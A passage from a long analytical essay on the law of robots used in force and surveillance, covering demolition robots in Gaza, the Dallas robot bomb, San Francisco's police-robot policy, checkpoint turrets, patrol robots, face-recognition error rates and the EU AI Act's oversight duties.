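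Most but not all residents had fled after Israeli warnings. Hesham Badawi said an explosion on 14 September destroyed his family's five-storey home and left him and 41 relatives homeless. He said he had received no warning. Reuters could not verify every detail of his account or establish the army's target.

Israel defends the blasts by citing booby traps. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Hamas had placed explosives in "just about every single building" in evacuated areas, and that the blasts set them off. JNS's *IDF deploys robotic APCs ahead of Gaza City offensive* reports an Israeli military estimate that the vehicles neutralised thousands of charges and saved many soldiers. The Jerusalem Post reports that army footage has often shown secondary explosions at places Israel attacked. Hamas denied booby-trapping buildings. Israel's military said necessity, distinction and proportionality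 guided its decisions, but it gave Reuters no evidence about particular buildings.

The missing evidence matters because the law has to be applied to each building separately. A house full of explosives that Hamas intended for approaching troops could be a lawful target, but the mere possibility that the house next door also contains explosives does not make it one. Ajith Sunghay, who heads the UN human rights office for the occupied Palestinian territory, told Reuters that the possibility of some booby traps could not justify mass destruction. Even when a house was a lawful target, the commander had to consider the homes around it, check whether anyone had stayed behind, and ask whether engineers or a smaller charge would be enough.

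Euro-Med Human Rights Monitor, a campaign group, goes further in TRT World's *Israel is using explosive robots in Gaza to kill Palestinians*, calling the vehicles indiscriminate weapons that are illegal by their nature. That claim is harder to defend, because an operator can drive one to a chosen building, and in open country the blast might harm no civilians. The stronger objection is to the particular attacks, in which several tonnes of explosives went off in streets full of homes. Two legal scholars and two of the military experts Reuters consulted thought such use might have broken humanitarian law. Without the army's records on each target, nobody outside it can say how many of the attacks broke the law.

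An operator with a good video feed could have controlled the vehicle perfectly until it detonated, and could have stopped it for a child in the road. But by then someone else had usually chosen the building and the size of the charge, and decided that a warning had been sufficient. Those decisions determine whether the attack is proportionate, and a rule that only required a person to trigger the detonation would not cover them. Article 36's demand for information about the weapon's effects comes closer to addressing the problem, as long as it also binds the planners.

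Gaza also complicates Arkin's premise. An uncrewed machine can wait without endangering a crew, but its owners can also send it out more often, because a failed mission loses them only an old vehicle. TRT World's *How Israel’s robotic bulldozers power a remote-controlled occupation in Gaza and beyond* quotes an Israeli official as saying that the army had used robotic tools in very small numbers for a decade and now used them on a large scale. Crew safety was one reason. Reuters' security sources gave others, including an American pause in deliveries of heavy bombs and a shortage of armoured bulldozers, so the reports do not establish how much of the demolition happened because it had become safer for the soldiers doing it.

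## When police may use force through a robot

In July 2016, police in Dallas, Texas, killed a man with a bomb carried by a robot. Israel's army later did something similar in Gaza City on a far larger scale, but it was fighting a war. Police have no enemy they may attack simply for belonging to the other side. Human rights law governs their use of force, as it does for soldiers who keep order in an occupied town or where violence stays below the threshold of armed conflict. That law permits force only in response to what a particular person is doing.

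### What police must show

The best-known international standard is the *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms*, which the UN Crime Congress adopted in Havana in 1990. The principles apply to police officers and to soldiers with police powers, but they are not legally binding. The right to life in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, does bind the states that have joined it. The UN Human Rights Committee, the group of experts who interpret the covenant, expects police to follow the principles. It explains the right to life in *General comment No. 36*, adopted in 2018.

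The two texts together impose five requirements. Suppose neighbours call the police because a man is shouting in his flat and waving a kitchen knife.

- *Legality.* National law must authorise the force and define clearly when officers may use it. That is not enough by itself, since a killing that national law permits can still breach the covenant.
- *Necessity.* Officers may use force only if gentler means have failed or plainly would fail. While the man is alone behind a locked door, they can talk to him and wait.
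- *Proportionality.* The harm to the man must be in proportion to the harm that the force prevents. Shooting him might be the only way to stop him wrecking the furniture, but it would still be unlawful. In war, proportionality protects civilians near the target. In policing it protects the target too.
- *Precaution.* Commanders must plan so that officers are less likely to need force, for instance by bringing shields and a negotiator.
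- *Accountability.* Officers must report deaths and injuries, independent authorities must be able to investigate, and the family must have access to a court. Senior officers answer for unlawful force that they knew or should have known about and did not try to stop.

The limits are tightest for lethal force. The committee accepts potentially lethal force only when it is strictly necessary to protect life or prevent serious injury from an imminent threat. Officers may not shoot an escaping prisoner who presents no such threat. Under the Basic Principles, they may shoot to kill only when this is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". They must also identify themselves and give a warning, unless that would be dangerous or pointless.

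An unarmed robot can help with most of this. The principles encourage governments to give police shields, helmets and bullet-proof vehicles so that they need weapons less often, and a robot that opens the man's door or carries a telephone to him serves the same purpose. Arming the robot creates new difficulties. For example, police must get medical help to anyone they injure as early as possible, but an armed robot can't bandage a wound, so medics have to be waiting nearby.

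The committee said that states should not develop or use autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment", in war or in peace, unless their use has been shown to conform with the right to life and other international law. It did not call for a ban, but a government that wants such a weapon for its police has to show beforehand that its use would be lawful.

### The Gibraltar shootings

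Human rights courts judge the planning of an operation as well as the shooting itself. On 6 March 1988, soldiers from the SAS, a British special-forces regiment, shot dead three IRA members in Gibraltar. The soldiers' superiors had told them that the three had parked a car bomb, that any of them could set it off by pressing a button, and that they would probably do so if challenged. When the suspects made sudden movements, the soldiers fired. None of the suspects was armed or carrying a detonator, and there was no bomb in the car. They had been planning an attack, but the explosives were still in Spain.

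The case reached the European Court of Human Rights as *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995). Under the European Convention on Human Rights, force that may kill must be "absolutely necessary". The judges found that the soldiers' actions did not in themselves violate the right to life, because the soldiers honestly believed, for good reasons, that they had to shoot. By ten votes to nine, the court nevertheless held that Britain had violated that right. The authorities had let the suspects into Gibraltar when they could have arrested them at the border. They had also made too little allowance for the possibility that they were wrong, and had sent in soldiers trained to keep firing until a suspect was dead. The nine dissenting judges agreed with the finding about the soldiers but rejected the majority's criticism of the planning.

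The majority's finding about a reported car bomb is especially relevant to robots. A soldier looked at the car from the outside, noticed that its aerial seemed out of place, and reported a *suspect* car bomb. He was not an expert in explosives or radio communications, and his report meant little more than that he could not rule out a bomb. The soldiers who fired said they had understood it to mean that there was definitely a bomb.

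The same thing could easily happen on an operator's screen. Software may calculate a 60% probability that a man is holding a gun, then draw a red box around him labelled "armed" without showing the operator the 40% chance that it is wrong. If the operator shoots, the court might accept that he honestly believed the man was armed. It would then ask who chose to display a guess as a fact, whether the operator had a second camera, and whether anyone had told him how often the label was wrong. An autonomous weapon has no honest belief for a court to examine, so a government defending its use would have to rely almost entirely on its planning, and therefore on whether the planners had allowed for every mistake the weapon was likely to make.

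### The case against autonomous police weapons

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, raised the issue of police robots in a 2014 report to the United Nations General Assembly. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with a Harvard Law School clinic, develops the argument at greater length. Combined, their reasoning has five premises and a conclusion:

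1. Police may use potentially lethal force only against someone who presents an imminent threat to another person.
2. Recognising that threat requires an understanding of the person's intentions and circumstances.
3. An autonomous weapon cannot understand these well enough.
4. Police must try less harmful means first, including persuasion and arrest.
5. An autonomous weapon cannot persuade or arrest anyone.
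6. Police therefore cannot lawfully let an autonomous weapon use lethal force.

Hardly anyone disputes the rule about imminent threats, and it already excludes many uses of force, including a gun that fires at anybody who climbs a fence, because such a gun responds to a category of people rather than to a threat from one of them. The Geneva Academy's *Defending the Boundary* describes a duty under human rights law to "individuate" the use of force and contrasts it with the scope for "categorical killing" in the law of war.

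Recognising a threat may not always require understanding intentions. If a man is firing a rifle into a crowd, his conduct is enough, and a camera and microphone could detect it. Heyns himself accepted in 2013 that a weapon set only to return fire might sometimes meet the legal standard on a traditional battlefield. His reports appear in the collection *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems*. In a town, though, the person shooting may be a plain-clothes officer or a shopkeeper defending himself. Most police encounters are also more ambiguous than a shooting. An officer might face a teenager with a replica pistol, or a man who ignores a shouted order because he is deaf. Human Rights Watch adds that people may not know how to behave in front of an armed machine, and that its software may mistake their fear for aggression.

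The claim that software can't judge these cases well enough is partly a forecast. Human Rights Watch words it cautiously, with phrases such as "at least at this point" and "it seems unlikely". Police officers also misjudge people, sometimes fatally, so if the only issue were the number of mistakes, better software could eventually defeat the argument. (Human Rights Watch has a separate objection based on human dignity, which better software would not answer.)

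But attackers are probably even rarer among the people police meet than fighters were in the shopping street example, so unless the software were extraordinarily accurate, most of the people it flagged would be harmless.

Persuasion is the weakest part of the case. Human Rights Watch sees little prospect at present of a weapon that could defuse a standoff as a person could. But software can now hold a fluent conversation without getting tired or losing its temper. An armed man might not believe its promises, though that is a problem of trust rather than conversational ability. The better reply is that the weapon doesn't need to do the talking, because a human negotiator can speak through a loudspeaker on the robot. The negotiator would also be available to decide whether to use force, so the police have little reason to leave that decision to software.

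Heyns wrote that unmanned systems generally allow force but not capture, and this mostly holds. An unusual exception occurred in Lubbock, Texas, in September 2024, when a remotely operated police robot put tear gas into a motel room where an armed man was hiding. When he crawled out, the robot drove on top of him and pinned him down. The capture still depended on a person steering the robot and officers coming to handcuff him.

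The Human Rights Committee asks governments to prove in advance that an autonomous weapon meets the police standard. The premises therefore make that proof very hard to provide, but they don't rule out that such a weapon could meet the standard.

According to UN News' *Growing use of drones in law enforcement may violate human rights*, Heyns also doubted that remotely operated weapons could do an officer's job, which includes helping people in need and using no more force than the situation requires. That is a fair warning about an operator who has only a camera and a gun. But it would go too far to conclude that remote weapons are always unlawful, because an operator with a good picture and officers close behind the robot can do much of what he asked for.

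### A robot has no life to defend

Officers who shoot someone usually say they feared for their own life or a colleague's. Using a robot in the officer's place removes much of that danger, so it might lead to fewer shootings. Arkin makes the same argument about frightened soldiers, and Heyns acknowledged it in his 2013 report.

A police robot that is alone with a suspect has almost no lawful use for a gun, which is a reason not to arm it. The Basic Principles allow officers to use firearms to protect people from death or serious injury, but not to protect equipment. If a man alone in a building shoots at a robot, he is damaging police property. Returning fire might be lawful on a battlefield, where he may be a target anyway, but in a police operation it would be unlawful unless he also threatened a person.

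The exceptions are cases where someone else is in danger, such as a hostage or a wounded officer lying in the street. The legal ground for shooting is then the defence of others, as it would be for an officer. The robot's great advantage, its ability to wait, also counts for much less because the person in danger needs help quickly.

Heyns also concluded that technology which gives police more ability to moderate force gives them a heavier duty to do so. A department with a robot available may find it harder to defend sending an officer through a door and then citing the danger he was in to justify force. The duty of precaution would favour sending the robot first, with a camera and a telephone.

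Police might not use a robot so patiently. Officers are usually waiting a few metres behind it, and they may treat an attack on the robot as a sign of what the suspect will do to them. Sometimes they will be right, but evidence of danger does not by itself permit them to kill.

### The bomb in Dallas

On 7 July 2016 Micah Johnson, an army veteran, opened fire on police at the end of a Dallas protest against killings by police. He killed five officers and wounded nine more. Police cornered him in a college building, where negotiators talked to him for about two hours. He laughed at them, said he wanted to kill white people, especially white officers, and claimed to have planted bombs.

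David Brown, the police chief, then approved a plan his officers had improvised that night. They put roughly a pound of plastic explosive on the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, drove the robot close to Johnson and detonated the charge, killing him. It was apparently the first time American police had used a robot to kill someone.

People chose the target, moved the robot, set off the charge and could have stopped at any point, so this was Level 1 on Sharkey's scale. That degree of control would satisfy nearly every definition of meaningful human control, but it doesn't show whether the killing was necessary.

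Brown said the other options would have put his officers in grave danger. Johnson had a rifle, held a position that was hard to approach, had already killed five people, and said he wanted to kill more. Nobody could reasonably have asked officers to rush him. Lethal force would have been easy to justify if he had broken out or had a clear shot at people the police could not move.

However, whether the force was necessary depends on the threat Johnson still posed, not on what he had done earlier that evening. He was surrounded and held no hostages. Brown compared the bomb with an assault by officers, but the police could also have kept talking, pulled back from his line of fire and waited until he was exhausted. The robot could perhaps have carried tear gas instead of the explosive. The claim about bombs made the situation more urgent, but it was also a reason not to set off an explosion nearby.

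Using an explosive makes the standard harder to meet. An officer with a gun may only wound a man and can stop after one shot, but a pound of plastic explosive beside him is almost certain to kill him. The police therefore had to show that an intentional killing was strictly unavoidable. On the public facts, the threat was grave enough for lethal force, but the police have not shown that they had run out of alternatives. A court following *McCann* would also ask why a large police department had to invent its plan on the spot. Part of the answer is that hardly anyone had foreseen police using a robot this way, though later departments cannot use that excuse.

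American law sets a less demanding standard. Courts there decide whether an officer's force was objectively reasonable under the circumstances, and the European convention doesn't apply. In 2018 a Dallas County grand jury declined to charge the officers, so they did not face trial, but that decision doesn't show that the killing met the international standard.

Although the robot decided nothing, it made killing Johnson the least dangerous option for the police. Without it, officers would have had to expose themselves to his rifle to kill him, and that risk would have been a strong reason to wait.

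### San Francisco changes its mind

A 2021 California law requires police departments to get approval from local elected officials for their policies on military-style equipment, including robots. While San Francisco was drafting its policy, Aaron Peskin, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, added a line forbidding the use of robots for force against anyone. The police replaced it with a line allowing them to kill with a robot when the risk to the lives of the public or officers was imminent and outweighed any other force option.

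The board approved an amended version by eight votes to three on 29 November 2022. The amendments required officers to first try other kinds of force or de-escalation, or conclude that these would not work, and allowed only a few senior officers to authorise lethal use. The police said they had no plans to mount guns on robots but might use them to deliver explosives. After protests and national attention, the board reversed itself on 6 December, also by eight votes to three. It prohibited lethal use for the time being and sent the question back to a committee.

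The amended policy was stricter than its reputation. It required an imminent threat to life, as the Basic Principles do, and it required identifiable people to make the decision. Its weakness came from the original wording, which compared a robot only with other kinds of force, although in Dallas the important alternative was to use no force and wait. The reference to de-escalation partly fixed this, but officers could skip de-escalation if they concluded that it would fail.

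Other places have made different decisions, some of them about flying drones. North Dakota banned lethal weapons on police drones in 2015 but left less-lethal ones legal. Police in Oakland considered robots armed with shotguns in 2022 and dropped the idea before the vote in San Francisco. In 2023 the Los Angeles city council accepted a donated robot dog for its police, who said they would not arm it. Legislators in Massachusetts proposed a ban on armed robots the same year, with exceptions for the military and bomb disposal, but the bill did not become law in that session. In India, police in Haryana used drones to drop tear gas on protesting farmers in February 2024.

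Local rules matter because international discussion focuses on war. The UN treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons does not cover riots. Heyns warned in 2016 that if the UN Human Rights Council did not address police weapons, nobody else would. Human Rights Watch wants a new treaty to cover policing as well as armed conflict.

### Tear gas, shocks and the turret in Hebron

Most weapons that companies offer for police robots are *less-lethal*, meaning they are designed to stop people without killing them. Amnesty International (2021) lists robots that fire tear gas grenades, rubber or plastic bullets and electric stun darts, and warns that these can kill. Heyns described armoured robotic launchers that also mark supposed troublemakers with paint.

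The Basic Principles encourage less-lethal weapons as an alternative to guns. But the Human Rights Committee wants them independently tested, and would allow police to use them only when less harmful measures have failed or would clearly fail. Heyns feared that the "less-lethal" label would make officers careless, because a weapon that is unlikely to kill may still be more force than the situation requires. The danger also depends on where the weapon is used. Tear gas can suffocate people or start a stampede in a confined space, and a stun dart can kill someone standing on a wall. A remote operator may see some of these hazards but miss others, such as a locked exit behind a crowd.

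In September 2022 the newspaper *Haaretz* reported that the Israeli army had installed a remotely operated turret in Hebron, in the occupied West Bank, above a checkpoint on Shuhada Street that many Palestinians pass through every day. The Associated Press reported a similar installation over the al-Aroub refugee camp that November. The turrets could fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. They used artificial intelligence to track targets, but the manufacturer, Smart Shooter, said that a person chose whom to target and what to fire. The army described the Hebron system as a trial.

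The company describes these as remotely operated weapons with software that helps them aim, so a human decides whether to fire. Israel says they reduce the danger to both soldiers and Palestinians. A soldier in a protected room has less reason to panic than one facing stones in the street, but he also risks nothing by firing early. People who must pass under the turret to get home can't negotiate with it as they might with a soldier at a gate. Comparing how often soldiers fired and who was hurt before and after the installation could show whether the turrets have reduced or increased the use of force. Without such figures, Israel's claim is plausible but unproven.

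The operator of a turret looks at somebody before firing, but a German system described in Heyns's 2014 report released tear gas automatically if an intruder ignored a warning and went further into a restricted area. Heyns came to regret using the word "lethal" in his earlier work on autonomous weapons because it excluded such systems. At an event organised by WILPF, a women's peace organisation, he said that autonomous systems that use tear gas or electric shocks are on the same continuum as autonomous weapons that kill.

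International standards are clearest about protests. In 2020 the Human Rights Committee declared that police must never use fully autonomous weapons against assemblies if "lethal force can be used" without meaningful human intervention. That wording doesn't cover tear gas. In 2016 Heyns and Maina Kiai, another UN expert, had set a broader rule, quoted by Human Rights Watch, that officers at an assembly must "remain personally in control of the actual delivery or release of force".

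Their rule is better because protests are very difficult for software to interpret. Human Rights Watch points out that peaceful protesters may wear gas masks and helmets, carry mock weapons, and push and shove without the assembly becoming violent. If 50 people in a crowd of 10,000 were throwing stones, and software flagged 95% of them and 1% of everyone else, it would flag about 48 stone-throwers and 100 peaceful protesters. Tear gas would make the result worse by spreading to people the software never flagged.

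An absolute ban on machines releasing less-lethal force without a human decision is harder to defend. Electric fences already shock people automatically, and many countries allow them with warning signs and limits on the current. But a fence differs from a robot that approaches people and selects which of them to shock, because a fence stays in place, shocks only people who touch it, and lets them move away.

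An automatic gas system inside a sealed vault is more like the fence. The intruder might be a thief, a lost cleaner or a child, and trespassing alone rarely justifies gassing anyone in a closed room. A locked door, an alarm and a guard would usually be enough, so the gas would fail the necessity test. The committee also says that only trained law enforcement officials may use less-lethal weapons. Less-lethal force, too, requires someone to judge whether the particular person needs to be stopped. The official who switched the system on would not have made that judgement, even if a government argued that he was its user.

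Remote electric weapons have met resistance even when a person controls them. In June 2022, after the school massacre in Uvalde, Texas, the American company Axon announced plans for a drone that could fire a Taser at a gunman. A human operator would have decided whether to fire. Most members of Axon's ethics board resigned, and the company paused the project.

### The robot makers' pledge

In October 2022 six companies promised in an open letter not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. They were Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and the Chinese firm Unitree. They also promised to check, where possible, how their customers intended to use the robots. Their worry was partly commercial, since people who associate walking robots with guns may not want one in a factory or on their street.

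The pledge contains no penalties and appoints nobody to check compliance. The signatories also said they had no objection to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves and uphold their laws. The pledge leaves out much of the market, including Ghost Robotics, which makes the Vision 60 robot dog. A version of that robot had appeared with a rifle at an American army trade show a year before the pledge. The pledge would not have prevented the Dallas killing either, because the robot used there was an ordinary bomb-disposal machine from a defence manufacturer that had not signed.

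A robot maker such as Unitree has little control over its products after it sells them. In May 2024, Chinese soldiers on an exercise in Cambodia displayed a robot dog armed with an automatic rifle. It closely resembled a Unitree model, but the company said that it did not sell to the Chinese military. That may be true even if the robot was a Unitree, because the company's robots are cheap and widely available, and a buyer can resell one or attach a gun to it. An American firm has also sold a flamethrower mounted on a robot dog that looks like one of Unitree's.

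The signatories may well have kept their promise not to build armed robots, since none of these episodes proves that a signatory mounted a weapon. But they have not prevented others from arming similar machines. Boston Dynamics supported the proposed ban in Massachusetts, which prosecutors could have enforced against its customers and competitors as well.

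## Robots that watch and identify people

An unarmed robot can still lead to an arrest or a shooting, because people act on what its cameras record. Most accounts of meaningful human control are about weapons, so they offer little guidance on unarmed robots.

A patrol robot can use its pictures in three ways. It can *show* a scene to a person, as when police look into a flat before entering. Its software can *flag* somebody by name or for behaviour it classes as suspicious. The robot can also *pass on a location* to someone who will make an arrest or open fire.

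If the robot only shows a scene, control means deciding where it goes, who watches and how long to keep the recording. If it flags people, control includes decisions made before it sets out, such as whose faces go on the list and how close a resemblance triggers an alert. If it passes on a location, control is harder because the person who acts on that information may never have seen the robot's pictures.

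### A mark on a soldier's map

Suppose a robot dog walks through a market in an occupied town while its software compares faces with a list of wanted men. The software finds a match, labels the man a suspect and marks his position in red on a map. A soldier on a roof 200 metres away sees the mark, finds the man through his rifle scope and shoots him.

A person fired, so the robot and the rifle together are not an autonomous weapon. But software picked out the man, which puts the arrangement close to Level 3 on Sharkey's scale, where a person approves a target that software has selected. (States disagree about whether identifying a target is itself a critical function.)

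If a robot marks a man as a suspect, that alone can't justify shooting him. At best, the mark means that his face resembles a photograph on a wanted list, which may include thieves and witnesses as well as fighters. Unless the list reliably shows that he is a fighter, being a suspect is only a reason to arrest him.

Marks also go out of date. If ten seconds pass between the match and the shot, a man walking at 1.5 metres a second has moved 15 metres. The soldier may then shoot somebody else who is standing at the marked spot, even though the software identified the right man.

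The soldier really decides only if something he could find out would make him hold fire. If he has only a red mark and a distant figure in a scope, he is confirming the machine's choice. He makes a real decision if he knows why the man is on the list and how good the match was, can watch him long enough to notice a mistake, and is free to refuse. An army could test this by adding false marks to exercises and counting how many its soldiers reject. If they fired at nearly all of them, requiring their approval would do little to prevent mistakes.

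The case is different when the robot's operator places the mark after looking at the man. Armies have long fired at targets that a distant spotter picked out, and a spotter can explain what he saw. But the operator may mean the mark as a possible match for someone else to check, while the soldier takes it as a confirmed target. In Gibraltar, a similar misunderstanding led soldiers to treat a suspected car bomb as a certain one. A mark would be safer if it showed who made it, when and on what evidence, and if it vanished after a few seconds. One named person should also be responsible for checking it.

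The closest public account of such a handover concerns software rather than a robot. In 2024 *+972 Magazine* reported, from interviews with unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that the army had used a program called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza for bombing. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to check that it was a man, although they knew the software was wrong in about one case in ten. The army denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers' account is right, their check would rarely have caught a man marked by mistake.

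### What patrol robots have recorded

Most public experience with these robots comes from police forces, cities and private owners. 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*, published with the non-profit Proof News, reports that security robots have been deployed at least 21 times in the United States since 2015, and that at least 13 of those deployments have ended. Four American trials and one in Singapore went as follows.

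| Trial | What the robot recorded | Who saw it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, robot dog, 2020–21 | Live video and sound | Police at the scene | Police returned it after a public outcry, then bought two more in 2023 |
| New York, Times Square subway station, 2023–24 | Video, without face recognition | Police, who could review it later | The city let the pilot expire |
| Singapore, Toa Payoh, 2021 | Video, with alerts for smoking, illegal hawking and badly parked bicycles | Officers in a control room | The trial finished after three weeks |
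| Dublin, Ohio, 2025–26 | Video of a public space | City police | The city stopped a two-year pilot in under ten months |
| Salem, Oregon, 2026 | Number plates and photographs of vehicles | City police | Three-month pilot, with no money to continue |

Singapore had also tried a robot dog in a park in 2020, during the pandemic. An operator steered it while it reminded visitors to keep their distance and used its cameras to estimate how many there were. Officials said it would not identify individuals. The Toa Payoh robot, Xavier, went further by flagging conduct, but officers received the alerts and chose how to respond.

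The Dublin robot led to no arrests or tickets. (Fox News' *Cyber expert says 'Robo-Cops' are a reality that 'could' happen* places it in a parking garage, and 404 Media in a downtown park.) A patrol is also meant to deter crime, so this doesn't prove that the robot failed. In Salem, complaints about the car park have fallen sharply since the robots left, but a police sergeant could not say whether the robots or new traffic-calming measures caused the drop. Neither result shows that robots prevent crime.

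Patrol robots can collect a great deal of data. MuckRock's *Is the new officer policing your local beat actually a robot?* used a public-records request to investigate a 400-pound robot that patrolled a park in Huntington Park, California, in 2019. The robot compared pictures with police databases and alerted officers to matches, according to *What the Watchbot Sees*, a newsletter article about robots from the same maker, Knightscope. It also picked up signals from nearby wireless devices, which can reveal a particular phone's movements. Police could download the data for two weeks. Yet when a woman pressed the robot's emergency button during a fight that year, the call did not reach the police and the robot told her to step out of the way, NBC News reported.

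Newer machines do more to flag people and vehicles. Ali's *Dubai Police robot patrol can identify wanted people and vehicles* describes an autonomous patrol vehicle with face and number-plate recognition, which Dubai's police displayed at a summit in November 2026. A robotic police station with humanoid robots, robot dogs and drones opened in Bantian, Shenzhen, China, in September 2026. NDTV Profit's *Robots Join China's Police Force As Autonomous Machines Take On Street Patrols* repeats claims that the robots detect suspicious behaviour, but it gives no error rates and takes some of its material from social media.

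Militaries disclose less about how they use such robots. In 2021 the US Air Force began patrolling parts of Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida with Vision 60 robot dogs, which send video to the base's security staff. Israeli troops have sent robot dogs into buildings and tunnels in Gaza ahead of soldiers.

### How often face recognition is wrong

The best figures on live face recognition in the street come from London, where police scan passers-by with cameras on vans and lamp posts. The force plans to extend its use of both this technology and drones, according to Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026).

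Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the London software in 2023. At the setting police then used, it recognised 89% of the people on the watchlist who walked past. With 10,000 faces on the list it wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000, and with 1,000 faces about one in 60,000. A longer list produces more false alerts because each passer-by has more chances to resemble somebody on it. If 30,000 people crossed a square each day, the longer list would produce about five false alerts a day and the shorter one about one every two days.

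Results in use have been better. In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces and counted ten false alerts among roughly 2,000. Eight of the ten people were Black. Ten cases are too few to measure a racial gap, and the count can't include wanted people whom the software missed.

The laboratory found a much clearer gap in other software, which British police use to search a national database with pictures taken earlier. At one setting, the software produced false matches for 5.5% of Black subjects, 4.0% of Asian subjects and 0.04% of white subjects. The choice of threshold for a match affects more people than any one officer's judgement. *The Guardian* reported in December 2025 that police chiefs had raised the threshold to reduce the bias, then lowered it again after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

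A robot dog would probably identify people less accurately than the London cameras. Police choose where to park a van and how to aim its cameras, while a robot dog films from below, on the move and in whatever light there is.

By January 2025, *The Washington Post* had found at least eight Americans whom police had wrongfully arrested after a false facial recognition match. Detroit police held one of them, Robert Williams, for about 30 hours in 2020 over stolen watches. In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who is no relation, on suspicion of exposing himself to a woman. Software had matched him to a blurred image, and the woman then picked his photograph from a set. He was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described. He spent more than two days in custody, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

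The woman's choice added very little to the software's match, because the software had selected Williams for his resemblance to the man in the image and she noticed the same resemblance. His height would have been a better check, since the software hadn't used it.

These arrests followed searches of old pictures. Live systems leave officers even less time. In February 2024, London police stopped Shaun Thompson, a youth worker, after a false alert near London Bridge. They questioned him for at least 20 minutes, asked for his fingerprints, and let him go after he showed them a copy of his passport. An innocent person can usually correct that kind of mistake if police come to talk to him, but the man in the market had no chance to do so.

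### The European Union's oversight rules

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that lawmakers amended in July 2026, turns human oversight into specific duties. Its strictest rule for police concerns *real-time remote biometric identification*, which means recognising people at a distance without a significant delay. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's mark-up, gives the current text. Police may not use such systems in public places unless this is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

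- to find missing people or particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to people's lives or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- to find or identify a suspect in a listed crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

National law must also permit the use, and a court or independent authority must approve each instance beforehand. In an emergency, police may start without approval, but they must apply for it within 24 hours, and if it is refused they must stop and delete the data. They may never base a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone only on the system's output.

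The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls the exceptions narrow. Their purposes are fairly narrow, but a robot looking for one suspect still has to scan everyone else in the street.

Searches of earlier recordings face looser rules. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, police searching for a suspect must request authorisation within 48 hours, unless they are identifying a potential suspect for the first time on the basis of verifiable facts. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) asks in its subtitle whether the ban on live use is "much ado about nothing". The question is fair because police could film a protest with a robot in the afternoon and search the footage for faces that evening. They would need a link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person, but such a link may not be hard to find at a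 large protest.

The European Commission's *Article 14* contains the duties that most resemble meaningful human control. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, overrule it and stop it. Before anyone acts on a remote identification, at least two competent people must separately verify it. But EU or national lawmakers who consider this two-person check disproportionate can waive it for police, border and asylum authorities, which are the authorities most likely to use a patrol robot.

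Even without a waiver, two officers comparing the same two photographs may both make the mistake the woman in New York made. The check would be stronger if one of them had to look for evidence against the match. A stop button has limits too, because it can halt a robot but can't recall a location a soldier has already received.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, postponed most of these duties.

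| Rule | Date it applies |
|---|---|
| Ban on real-time identification by police, and its exceptions | 2 February 2025 |
| Human oversight, the two-person check and rules on later searches | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for older, unchanged systems that public authorities use | By 2 August 2030 |
| Systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes | The Act does not apply |

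In 2027, a police force could therefore buy a robot that identifies people and have until August 2030 to meet the oversight duties, though the ban on live use already applies.

The Act doesn't cover the robot dog in the market, because military use is excluded and the market is outside the EU. Inside the EU, the exclusion applies only to AI systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. If an army lends its robot to the police for an ordinary criminal investigation, the Act should cover that use. It is less clear whether the Act applies when soldiers guard a railway station after a terrorist attack. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* discusses the difficulty of separating national security from public security. A government that wants fewer restrictions has a reason to classify such a use as national security.

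### Is watching harmless without a weapon?

A camera does not injure anyone, and police have always been free to look at people in the street. Watching can also save lives. In February 2021, New York police sent their robot dog into a Bronx flat where armed men had held two people captive, and found that the gunmen had gone. In March 2024, a man barricaded in a house in Barnstable, Massachusetts, shot a state police robot dog that was searching for him, and the bullets might otherwise have hit an officer. If a robot shows police that a child is behind a door, they can also avoid firing through it.

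Many forces want robots for this work. HuffPost Greece's *Ρομποτικοί σκύλοι στην υπηρεσία της ασφάλειας* reports that Athens has given its municipal police a robot dog, and that the US immigration agency ICE plans to spend up to $2 million on such robots, partly to inspect buildings before its agents enter.

But an officer on a corner forgets most of the faces he sees and can't compare them with 10,000 others. In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police identified him from pictures online, probably with face recognition, and appear to have used live cameras to find him in the metro a few days later. A court fined him for failing to give notice of a demonstration. Nobody pointed a weapon at him, and people made every decision after the match, but in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia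 had violated his privacy and his freedom of expression. It warned that face recognition could discourage people from protesting.

People living under occupation can't avoid the cameras by staying away from protests. Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023) describes a system called Red Wolf at Israeli checkpoints in Hebron, where the army also mounted a remotely operated turret. Red Wolf scans Palestinians' faces without their consent and adds those it doesn't recognise to its database. Soldiers use the results to decide who may pass, so a missing or mistaken record can keep a resident from getting home. Israel's army says it uses such technology for security and to reduce friction with residents. Faster checks may help with that, but the residents had no say in the army's decision to use the system and have no vote over the army.

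The benefits and the harms come mostly from different uses. In the Bronx and in Barnstable, the robot only had to show officers a room, not identify the neighbours, and police could have deleted the pictures after any investigation. Most of the harm to protesters and to residents of Hebron comes from identifying people and keeping the records, so a city can get much of the benefit for hostages and officers without putting face recognition on its robots.

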